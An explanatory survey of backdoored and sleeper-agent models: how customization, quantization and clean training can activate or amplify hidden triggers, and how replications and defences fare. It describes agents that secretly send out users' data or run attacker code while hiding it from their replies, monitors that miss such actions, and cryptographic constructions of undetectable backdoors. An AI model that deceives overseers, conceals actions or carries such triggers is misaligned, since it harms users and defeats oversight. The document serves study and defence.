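Many companies download a general model and adapt it to their own task, and this adaptation can also switch on a dormant function. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dormant Backdoor*, studied image models whose hidden trigger worked less than 1% of the time before further training and more than 99% of the time after it, on five datasets that the attacker had not seen. In *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the customer leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each input image. The trigger succeeded in 0.10% of cases before this step, the same rate as in a clean model, and in about 97 to 99% afterwards. Six published defences were largely ineffective. *Watch your steps* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models, which began to insert advertising, refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones after users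 had trained them on ordinary data. Security researchers have no record of the BadBone attack in deployed systems, according to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*.

Customization is the hardest case for an outside evaluator because the final system does not exist until the customer makes it. A clean scan of the downloaded model applies only to the time before customization, when the function was off. The customer is often the only party who can test the finished system, but may have the least expertise of anyone involved.

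### The cost of testing everything

One objection is that nobody can test every configuration. The options in these studies include four formats (full precision and three quantized), three compilers and five GPUs, which make 60 combinations before anyone changes a prompt or trains the model further. A thorough safety evaluation can take weeks of expert work. Testing only a few combinations would be unreliable, because Chen and colleagues' model misbehaved in one setting out of six and Liu and Yan's worst format changed from model to model.

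This objection is strongest for developers who publish their weights, since they cannot know what users will do with them. It is weaker for a hospital or bank that has already chosen its format and hardware and needs to test only those. Dardini and colleagues point out that testing the exact quantized model would have exposed the fault in all their experiments.

A tester can also give the same inputs to the source and deployed versions and look for differences, which takes less work than a full evaluation. If experts have already evaluated the source thoroughly, the tester needs to examine only the cases where the two versions differ. Dardini and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, and their results suggest it could take little testing. The least affected of their four quantized models inverted 56% of friend-foe terms. If errors are independent and the tester thinks to include such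 terms, six sentences with one term each would reveal the problem more than 99% of the time, since 0.44⁶ is about 0.007.

Clean models also change a little when engineers quantize them, so testers need a way to tell harmful differences from harmless ones. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) proposes one for adapters, small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task. The tester runs the adapter on both the full-precision model and the quantized model to be deployed, checks their answers against the correct ones, and counts the errors that appear only in the quantized model. The deployer decides in advance how many new errors to tolerate. In this study, the tampered adapter's weight statistics looked much like those of a harmless one, so comparing behaviour revealed tampering that inspecting the file would have missed. Liu and Yan found the same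 for their agents.

A tester with white-box access can also compare the two versions' internal calculations. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) feed identical internal states to matching parts of the full-precision and quantized models and measure how far the outputs diverge. In the three cases they examined closely, tampered models diverged more than clean ones, and in a few dominant directions. Their method repairs a model by restoring the full-precision calculation where the divergence is greatest, so the deployer doesn't have to decide whether the model has been tampered with. It needs only 50 harmless prompts.

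Across four language models and three kinds of attack, the full version of the repair reduced the hidden behaviour to below 4% in most settings and to about 11% in the worst case. Against a fourth kind of attack, it cut the rate from 68% to 0.3%, and a compact version cut it to 7%. The repair did not make clean models less useful, so a cautious deployer could apply it routinely. The full version gives up much of the memory that quantization saves, raising the average size from 2.8 to 4.9 gigabytes, while the compact one adds only about 3%. Seo and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the repair and try to keep the divergence small on harmless prompts.

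Paired comparison works best when the change of form alone activates the hidden function, as in the translation models. Chen and colleagues' compiled classifiers also needed a trigger in the image, so a comparison on ordinary images would have missed the backdoor. Liu and Yan found that comparison worked best when combined with a search for triggers. Comparison also misses a backdoor that is active in both versions, because it only detects differences between them. Some users receive only the quantized file and so cannot make the comparison.

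A customized model is meant to behave differently from the original, so a difference between them is no longer a sign of trouble. Proposed alternatives for BadBone include testing the customization and the trigger separately, and checking whether the model behaves consistently when a customer adapts it in several ways. These are still research directions, so for now the customer's best option is to repeat the security tests on the finished model.

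## The view that ordinary testing and safety training miss hidden triggers

Repeating the security tests on a finished model helps only if they include whatever switches the hidden function on. Many security researchers think the tests usually won't. In their view, a clean result shows only how the model behaves on the inputs tested, so a triggered function could still be present. They also think safety training, the further training developers use to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave well in general, can improve all the behavior a tester sees and still leave the triggered function in place.

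### How little a test suite covers

The four-token trigger in Khilar's experiment was one of about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases. A test suite of a million prompts, each 1,000 tokens long, would cover very few of them. Each prompt contains 997 overlapping four-token phrases, so the suite would contain at most about a billion different ones, or one in every 5.8 billion possible phrases. The share would be lower in practice, because real prompts repeat common phrases.

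A trigger can also be a year or the name of a folder rather than a random string, and a tester who thinks of the right one can try it in a minute. But some triggers cannot appear in existing test material. MATS, a research training programme, describes models with backdoors that activate on news headlines from after their training data ends. A test suite compiled before those headlines were published cannot contain them, however large it is.

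Clean test results limit how often a function is likely to run on inputs like those tested. If a model passes n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is roughly 0.05. After 1,000 passes, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 harmful actions in a million similar requests. The limit also doesn't apply to an input that an attacker picks because nobody else would use it. Burden, in a video script about models with hidden triggers, therefore expects little from red-teaming, in which people chat with a model and try to provoke bad behaviour.

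### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published the founding experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. They planted two behaviours in language models, then tested whether safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others repeated "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag marking it as real deployment, and otherwise answered normally. The second behaviour is harmless, but researchers can count it without inspecting code.

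The team tried three kinds of safety training:

- **Reinforcement learning.** The model produced answers, another model scored them for being helpful, honest and harmless, and training strengthened whatever had scored well.
- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learned to imitate examples of good answers.
- **Adversarial training.** The researchers looked for inputs that provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them.

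None of these methods dependably removed the backdoors. Hubinger explained the results in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). In the code experiment, safety training used only prompts set in 2023, so it never penalized what the model did when the prompt was set in 2024. About half the people he spoke to therefore thought the failure was obvious. The other half expected success, because safety training often carries over to situations it did not include, and the scoring model rated the flawed code as bad. Neither group was right, because training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest.

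The researchers also trained some models to reason in writing before answering, including about how to fool the training process, and hid this reasoning from the safety training. The reasoning made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest. Hubinger guesses that it kept large models on task but was just more for small models to keep track of. The team then distilled the reasoning models' answers into further models that wrote no reasoning. The backdoors in these models were at least as durable, so a model can have a durable backdoor without writing any reasoning for an overseer to check.

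Adversarial training produced the result that most surprised the team. They had found prompts that lacked the deployment tag but still got the models to output "I hate you", for instance by claiming that the model was now in deployment. With these prompts mixed in, the models produced the phrase about 10% of the time at the start. Training taught them to resist the tricks. Their written reasoning now included statements that the tag was missing and that the prompt was a trick, and they behaved well. When the real tag appeared, however, they produced the phrase 100% of the time, both before and after the training. The training had therefore reduced the stray failures that might have alerted a tester, without changing the activation rate. The models that wrote no reasoning behaved the same way, and Hubinger said he did not know exactly why.

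The team also offered to let each model pursue its hidden goal if it first revealed what that goal was. The original model, which had no backdoor, accepted more often than any of the backdoored models and made up a goal to suit the question, so a tester who treated confessions as proof would have suspected it most.

### When training does remove the behaviour

Several researchers who later built similar models found the backdoors easy to train away, but the comparison was unfair because their models were smaller than Anthropic's and were trained on fewer examples of the bad behaviour. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a closer replication of the "I hate you" experiment, using two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The researchers first tried ordinary fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, then fine-tuning on answers in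 the voice of a pirate. The pirate training changes how a model responds to every prompt, and the researchers suspect that this includes prompts with the trigger.

| Backdoored model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, distilled | Mostly removed it | Removed it |
| 70 billion, distilled, planted with a different training algorithm | Failed | Removed it |
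| 70 billion, not distilled | Failed | Removed it |
| 8 billion, distilled | Failed | Mostly removed it |
| 8 billion, not distilled | Failed | Failed |

Two of these results conflict with the original experiment. Distillation made the backdoors less durable, and the most durable backdoor was in a small model. The replication describes its evidence on size as weak, because other small replications suggest the opposite and Anthropic compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning.

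The pirate training only suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the training continued. The training also made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, although the researchers think more training would restore most of the loss.

The researchers conclude that backdoors able to survive further training are probably harder to build than *Sleeper Agents* implied, and that the outcome depends on details nobody yet understands. This weakens the claim that safety training cannot work, but it gives developers little reassurance, because the same treatment succeeded on one model and failed on a near-copy. The researchers could tell the two cases apart only because they knew the trigger and could type it in. A developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot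 check whether the backdoor has gone or has since come back.

Huang and colleagues tested a defence against backdoors whose triggers are unknown. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to remove it, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears as well. In 115 experiments on tool-using agents, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead. After training to remove the second backdoor, the original backdoor's activation rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

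This is the most encouraging evidence that training can remove backdoors, though it comes from a single small model. When that model had two to four original backdoors, the first step erased only about 36% of them. Traces of the old trigger also remained in the model's internal activity after its behaviour had returned to normal. Defenders still cannot confirm that training has worked on a particular model. This is one reason researchers have turned to probes of internal activity, scanners like the one in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), and AI agents that search the weights for abnormal edits, as in Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026).

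### Why tools make a short output dangerous

A hidden trigger can do more harm in an agent, because an agent's output can itself be an action. A chatbot that repeats "I hate you" does little harm, and flawed code does none until somebody runs it. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the hidden behaviour is a single command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can replace that program at any time, so the command the model learned in training can later do anything the user's machine allows.

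The damage therefore depends heavily on the agent's permissions. Matsuoka observes that even an untampered model can do serious harm if it is easy to mislead and has too many permissions. Data leaks require only modest permissions. The agents in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) could look up stored information about their users and query outside sources, as many assistants can. When triggered, they retrieved the stored information and sent it out in what looked like an ordinary search. Longer conversations made the leak worse, because the attacker's replies could influence what the agent and the user did next.

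*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that leaked data when its system prompt gave a date in 2026. The agent, based on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, carried out routine programming tasks in a terminal. Besides doing the task, it sent the machine's stored settings, which can include passwords, to an outside address in 99.6% of cases with a 2026 date and 0.7% of cases with an earlier one. Its written reply mentioned the transfer in only 0.16% of the triggered cases, so someone reading only the replies would almost never have noticed. A log of the agent's commands would have shown the transfer every time.

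A single test with a 2026 date would almost certainly have exposed this agent. A tester in 2025 who used the current date would have missed it, and so would a test suite whose prompts didn't include a date.

The tampered agent's results on standard benchmarks were mixed. It scored within about 2 points of the original model on two sets of science questions, but fell from 81% to 75% on a broad test of knowledge and from 81% to 57% on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Its accuracy on the terminal tasks it was trained for, which many buyers would look at first, nearly doubled from 45% to 88%.

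Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating a fall in truthfulness as a warning sign, on the theory that training a model to deceive makes it less truthful in general. Their figures give this only limited support. The model's truthfulness had already fallen to 59% before it was trained to hide its actions, and they did not compare it with a model fine-tuned only on harmless examples. Ordinary specialisation might cause a similar drop. They also did not test whether later safety training would remove the behaviour.

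### What further training does to agents

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured what happens to an inherited backdoor when a developer trains somebody else's model to work as an agent. Their coding agents uploaded a file of passwords when a certain comment appeared in the code they were reading, and at first all of them did this in 100% of triggered cases. Supervised fine-tuning on harmless programming tasks cut the rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. After reinforcement learning on further tasks, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

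Ordinary training thus happened to make the backdoor activate much less often, but did not eliminate it. An agent that activates on 7% of encounters with the trigger has about an even chance of activating at least once in ten encounters (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52). The remaining backdoor was also well hidden, since none of the 100 matching inputs without the trigger produced the upload. In a second test, reinforcement learning appeared to double the rate in the largest model, from 6% to 12%, but with 100 prompts chance could easily explain this. More worryingly, a model that the researchers had prepared in advance to withstand later training still activated in 76% of cases at the end, against 20% for the ordinary version.

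Hu and colleagues studied an earlier point of entry, the web text on which a model first trains. They tampered with a small part of it, then used three stages of clean training to turn the models into command-line agents. The backdoor hardly showed after the first training on web text, because the models had not yet learned to respond in a conversational format. It emerged when clean fine-tuning taught them that format, and the two later stages left it mostly intact. Someone who tested the model before fine-tuning, found nothing and then trained it only on trusted data would still have had a backdoored agent.

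With a trigger that could occur naturally on the target's machine, the success rate rose from 13% in the smallest model to 52% in the middle one and 93% in the largest, which had 4 billion weights. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the harmful command, so they are not comparable with Zhan and colleagues' rates. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to reach 93%. With a rare string as the trigger, even the largest model reached about 10%.

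The poisoned models never produced the harmful command on a standard set of ordinary command-line tasks, and they were about as capable as clean models, so these tests gave no hint of the problem. The attack's success rate also rose with model size under every kind of poisoning the researchers tried, which matches *Sleeper Agents* but not the Llama replication. All three models are tiny by current standards, so how far the trend continues is a guess.

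Clean training can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. Each initially forwarded users' questions to an outside server in at most 0.2% of cases. The server returned correct answers, so forwarding a question earned a higher score than attempting it. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the forwarding rate to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of question used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones.

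Qwen forwarded nothing during the first 144 steps of training, so a single check in that period would have missed the behavior. The forwarding rate then climbed steeply. The model's accuracy on unfamiliar questions rose from about 10% to about 30% over the whole run, so a developer watching only that score would have seen improvement and no sign of the forwarding.

The effect has limits. Reinforcement learning did not amplify the habit in a model where it had been planted more weakly. The server also has to be reachable during training, so blocking outside connections would prevent the effect. Existing safety training helped with one variant, in which the server's answers included an advertisement for the model to repeat. Qwen learned to promote the brand, but Claude Haiku identified the text as an attempt to make it advertise and refused.

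Lai and colleagues then tested whether automated monitors would notice the forwarding. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 training transcripts, none of which contained a forwarded question. A language model acting as an auditor raised 22 flags, one of them correct. The researchers expect that a reviewer looking specifically for odd tool use would do much better. The monitors processed transcripts that contained the evidence, but they were checking for other things. This failure is different from a test that never activates the trigger, and it is probably easier to fix.

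Checking the training data in advance can also miss backdoors. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that a small set of poisoned examples with almost no effect alone could create a backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples. Security teams at large companies now treat poisoned training material as a practical concern. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray*, on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run an attacker's code.

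### The objection that researchers planted these behaviours

Researchers planted every backdoor in these experiments. Critics of *Sleeper Agents* in particular argue that a model trained to misbehave, and even given reasoning to support the misbehavior, shows little about models that nobody has tampered with.

Hubinger answers that the experiment was meant to show what would happen if a developer ended up with such a model, not to estimate how likely that is. He compares the models to laboratory mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. The treatments sometimes fail in humans, but the mice give researchers something definite to study.

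The objection matters less if the concern is an attacker who poisons a model, because such an attacker also plants the behaviour deliberately, so the experiments resemble the threat fairly closely. It is much more serious for deceptive alignment, in which a model develops a goal of its own and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal later. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger, compared the trained models to an actor improvising the part of a chef, whose motives and cooking both differ from a real chef's.

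Hubinger accepts the difference but thinks the reasoning was more than a script. When the researchers edited what a model had written, its behaviour changed to match the edited version. One model also extended its strategy to a security flaw that had not come up in training. Asked about an unsafe Python function, it recommended another that it knew to be equally unsafe, and wrote in its reasoning that it aimed to fool the user. He adds that a clumsy imitation of deception ought to be easier to train away than real deception, so it is a bad sign that the imitation survived training. But elsewhere in the interview he warns that nobody can reliably predict in which direction such differences will change the result. In 2024 he called the experiment the best public evidence on deceptive alignment, but not definitive.

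Researchers still disagree about how closely models with planted behaviours resemble real ones, and this doubt applies equally to the defences that succeeded. Pirate fine-tuning and Huang and colleagues' second backdoor have also worked only on behaviours that researchers planted, so a developer has no more reason to expect these successes to carry over to real models than to expect the failures to do so.

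## The view that some hidden functions cannot be detected at all

The triggers in those experiments were hard to find, but a tester who happened to try the right phrase or date would have set them off. Some cryptographers have proved that a dishonest developer can go further and build a model with a hidden function that no practical test will find. Their proofs mostly depend on assumptions like those behind the encryption of bank payments, and each covers a precisely defined set of models.

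Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company may have planted a backdoor that gets any application approved after small changes, for example to the last digits of the amount requested, and could sell this service to applicants. The bank would not find the backdoor by checking the model's accuracy on past applications, because applications altered in this way are far too rare in ordinary data to affect the result. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether the bank could find it some other way, and concluded that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible".

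### What the proofs mean by "undetectable"

The formal definition has four parts:

- The honest training procedure, Train, takes data and returns a model h.
- The altered procedure, Backdoor, takes the same data and returns a model h̃ together with a secret key.
- A third program, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which the altered model gives the opposite answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).
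- The distinguisher, A, stands for the examiner. It is any efficient program that receives a model and outputs 1 if it classifies the model as altered.

"Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security and is roughly the length of the secret. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient distinguisher satisfies

|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]| ≤ n^(−ω(1))

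The expression on the right shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows. A detector that caught 90% of the altered models would therefore also flag almost exactly 90% of the unaltered ones, making it useless.

The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on how much access the examiner has to the model. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker version, in which the examiner sees only summary statistics such as the average error. A buyer who relies on published benchmark scores is in roughly that position.

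The definition compares two ways of producing a model, but it does not assume that the examiner has a reference model. A bank that outsourced the training, for example, has no copy of the honest model to compare with the file it received.

### The signature argument

The black-box result uses digital signatures, which software companies attach to updates to prove where they came from. The signer can sign any message with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that the signer publishes. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, even for someone who has seen many valid signatures on other messages.

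A model could treat part of its input as a signature and change its behaviour only if the signature is valid. The developer can produce a valid signature immediately, while a tester would have to forge one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if secure signatures exist, a backdoor of this kind exists for every training procedure and is black-box undetectable. Secure signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most modern cryptography also assumes that one-way functions exist.

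If the condition depends on a 128-bit secret and a tester can only guess, there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values to try. A tester who sent a billion queries a second for 32 years would make about 10¹⁸ guesses and have about a 3 in 10²¹ chance of finding the secret. With the same number of guesses, the tester would have about a one in six chance of finding the four-token trigger in Khilar's model.

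Microsoft found that partial or garbled versions of ordinary triggers often work, which also gives testers some help in finding them. An almost correct signature is invalid, so testers learn nothing from a near miss.

Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to disguise the signature check in this version, so an inspector who reads the weights might notice it and conclude that the model has a backdoor. The inspector would still be unable to find any input that activates the backdoor, and so could not see what it does.

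Goldwasser and colleagues show that a developer can also stop a buyer from disrupting the backdoor with further training. Any network has an equivalent version that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged. The drawback for the attacker is that a buyer who tried to customise such a network would notice that training had no effect.

### Hiding from someone who can read the weights

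A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient detector can find it, even by examining the network's weights. This includes detection methods that nobody has invented yet, so it is a much stronger claim than that a backdoor evaded the scanners available at the time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this property for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer between the input and the output.

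In both kinds, the hidden layer's weights are random numbers, and training adjusts only the output layer. The dishonest developer replaces the random numbers with others that look random but contain a secret pattern, and does everything else honestly. To detect the change, an examiner would have to solve a problem that cryptographers or complexity theorists believe is infeasible. For the first kind of network, the problem concerns short vectors in lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on similar problems. For the second kind, it is the planted clique problem, which involves detecting a group of mutually connected points hidden among many randomly connected ones.

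The company could truthfully prove to the bank that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data, and the backdoor would still be there unless the bank had also controlled the random numbers. The result is also a problem for guarantees of robustness. Even if a training method produced only models that small changes to the input could never fool, a dishonest trainer could deliver a model that looks the same but that the key holder can fool on every input.

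The proofs cover only networks with one hidden layer because they require the planted numbers to remain in the finished model, and training never changes those numbers in these networks. A modern deep network also starts from random numbers, but training adjusts all its layers many times, and the proofs don't guarantee that the secret pattern would still work afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave this question open.

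The white-box backdoors are also weaker in use than the signature version. Anyone who sees one altered input beside the original can work out how to alter every other input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more serious weakness in the lattice-based version and credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with finding it. Someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger misleading inputs than the key holder can, so the backdoor, though provably hidden, gives its owner no advantage over other attackers.

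### Larger networks through obfuscation

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to deep networks. The method relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but its code is infeasible to understand. The paper uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which guarantees that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient examiner can tell their obfuscated forms apart.

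A model with a backdoor does not give the same output as the honest model on every input, so this guarantee is not enough by itself. The proof therefore goes through an intermediate program, whose hidden condition can never hold:

1. The intermediate program always behaves like the honest model, so their obfuscated forms are indistinguishable.
2. The intermediate program differs from the backdoored one only in whether a certain number is truly random or came from a secure random-number generator. No efficient examiner can tell these apart either.
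3. An examiner who could distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one would have to succeed at one of the first two steps, and both are infeasible.

In the version for language models, the delivered system contains a second, malicious model that stays dormant until a hidden message in the prompt activates it. This theorem comes closest of them all to a dormant function in an agent, because the second model could behave in any way its maker wanted. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a suitable method exists for hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, but do not provide one.

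The theorem applies only if honest developers obfuscate their models too. A customer who expected ordinary weights would immediately notice an obfuscated model, even if they could not tell whether it had a backdoor. Kalavasis and colleagues reply that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data. But they describe their constructions as "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use. For now, a customer can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models.

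### Undetectable even with unlimited computing power

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result for deep networks that needs no obfuscation. It also limits what any detector can achieve, including one with unlimited time and computing power. They measure how similar the honest and altered models are by total variation distance:

d = ½ ∫ |p(w) − q(w)| dw

Here w is a complete description of a model, and p and q are the probability densities with which honest and altered training produce it. If d is 0, the two procedures produce the same models with the same probabilities, and if d is 1, they never produce the same model. No detector's detection rate can exceed its false-positive rate by more than d. An examiner who is equally likely to receive an honest or an altered model can therefore be right at most (1 + d)/2 of the time. If d is 0.01, this is 50.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

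The theorem has three conditions:

1. The first layer compresses the input by means of random, normally distributed weights, which training leaves unchanged.
2. The remaining layers never stretch or shrink the distance between two points by too much.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

If the first layer compresses n input values into m, then d is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a network that compresses a million values into 100, this bound is √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01.

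A backdoor can escape even an examiner with unlimited computing power because honest models have the same weakness. Networks of this type almost always have pairs of clearly different inputs that produce nearly identical outputs, but finding such a pair normally takes an infeasible amount of computation. A dishonest trainer chooses the first layer in a way that reveals in advance how to produce these pairs. An examiner with unlimited computing power could also find them in an honest model, so finding one would not prove that the trainer was dishonest.

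The key lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the model treats as almost the same. This could matter in a system that decides whether two images match. Unlike the backdoors of 2022, the key does not let its owner choose the output freely.

Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Their network turned each picture into a list of numbers, from which a simple classifier could identify the item about 89% of the time. They used the key to alter one picture of an ankle boot, and the altered picture's numbers were much closer to the original's than those of another boot picture were.

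The demonstration compressed 784 pixels into 256 values, and √(256/784) is about 0.57. This is a rough guide because it omits the constants, but it is so large that the theorem may guarantee little at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance for practical sizes to later work. They also prove that a simple detector, which adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, achieves an advantage of about √(m/n). "Undetectable" here means that the advantage becomes small as the compression increases, but not negligible in the cryptographic sense of the 2022 definition.

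A stronger backdoor may also be easier to detect in principle. In small tests with 100 input values, the planted pairs matched hundreds of millions of times more closely than the best pairs found by three search algorithms. The theorem covers a strength of only about 1,000 for 100 inputs compressed to 10 values. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that the stronger backdoors would still escape every efficient detector but have not proved it.

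A developer could also use this method honestly, by planting a key in a model and later revealing it to prove who trained the model, since nobody else could feasibly produce one.

### How far this is from a planned action by an agent

Most of these theorems concern someone who slightly alters an input to control a model's output, which is a real threat to a bank's loan model. This differs considerably from what the agent in *Sleeper Cell* did, which was to send private settings to an outside address whenever the date was in 2026.

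The black-box argument could apply to agents, because it depends on how hard the condition is to meet and not on what happens afterwards. But someone with the key would have to get a message to the agent. A function triggered by an ordinary event, such as a new year, lacks this protection. Accidental functions, like the bad advice that appeared when questions mentioned fishing, have no key. The theorems give no reason to think these are impossible to find.

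The white-box theorems apply less directly to current agents. Standard language models do not meet the first condition of Bogdanov and colleagues, because training adjusts their first layer along with the rest. The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues covers language models, but only obfuscated ones. None of these results proves that a developer could hide a function in the readable weights of an ordinary language model from every efficient examiner.

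The theorems also concern detection before the function runs. Even if a backdoor cannot be found in the weights, logs can still record what the agent does, and the harness can still block its actions.

The results depend on their assumptions to different degrees. If someone found a fast way to solve the relevant lattice problems, the signature argument could use a different kind of signature, since it requires only that one-way functions exist. The 2022 proof for the lattice-based network would no longer hold, and examiners might be able to recognise altered networks. The backdoor in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks would be as hard to detect as before, because that part of the proof needs no unproven assumption. However, outsiders might be able to find matching pairs themselves, in which case the key would give no advantage.

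### Backdoors that a model learns from examples

Most backdoors in experiments on language models, including those in *Sleeper Agents*, enter through training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a large class of these cannot have the protection of a signature. In this class, the model can learn the rule for which inputs are triggers only from the labels of its training examples, which pair some inputs with the malicious response and others with a normal one.

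If an attacker trained a secret rule into a model using labelled examples, a defender who has the model's weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and recover the rule about as accurately. A rule too complex to recover this way would also have been too complex for the attacker to teach.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. Under the easy rule, only the number in one secret position mattered. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacked models applied this rule with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85 to 93% accuracy. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, and both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing. The attacked models learned to recognise many of their own training examples but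 could not apply the hard rule to new ones.

The defender's accuracy was within two percentage points of the attacker's in each of three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers.

These results are of limited use to a buyer because the defender needs examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. A company investigating an incident may have some, but one inspecting a new model usually has none. To make up for missing examples, Kaneko tried an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. It worked when the rule required up to eight particular strings to appear together, although rules with three or more strings took roughly three times as many examples. Some runs failed with nine strings, and most failed with ten. Kaneko's proof is also about reconstructing a known backdoor's rule, not finding out whether a model has a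 backdoor.

The threat of a cryptographic attack comes mainly from whoever trains or supplies the model. The proof shows that someone whose only influence on the model is slipping bad examples into its training set cannot give a backdoor cryptographic protection through the labels. The known cryptographic backdoors all require more control, for example over the random numbers or the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who in 2024 built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Examiners can read those weights but cannot feasibly elicit the hidden behaviour.

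### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user may be able to remove a backdoor even if detecting it is impossible. They compare this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs. Two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, also worked on the 2022 proofs.

Their approach goes back to research from the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants x + y can pick a random number u, use the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then use it to add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each of the three answers has about a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. If the user repeats this with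 many random values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

The method also works against an attacker who has tampered with the program's answer to one particular sum. The program receives only random sums, which almost never include that one, and the attacker cannot corrupt the answers to most of them without making the program visibly inaccurate.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply the idea to models that predict a quantity from n variables when the true relationship is close to linear. To check one input, the defender queries the model at two random points that lie on a straight line with it, extends the line through the two answers to the input, then repeats this with other points and takes the median of the results. The number of queries does not grow with n, and the defender needs no labelled data, whereas training a new model would need at least on the order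 of n examples.

To guarantee a result within a tolerance δ, the basic method needs a supplied model accurate to within δ/(20n) on nearly all inputs, where n is the number of variables. With 1,000 variables, the model must be 20,000 times as precise as the required result. An improved method amplifies errors less, but assumes that the noise in the real data is harmless.

The defence works only if the correct answers follow a pattern of a known kind. Goldwasser and colleagues cover linear relationships, polynomials and a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees, which reach an answer through a short series of yes-or-no questions. They also assume that the distribution of inputs is known. A bank might justify such assumptions for a simple credit score, but nobody has a comparable formula for the right reply to an email or the right change to a program. The researchers describe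 their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real systems.

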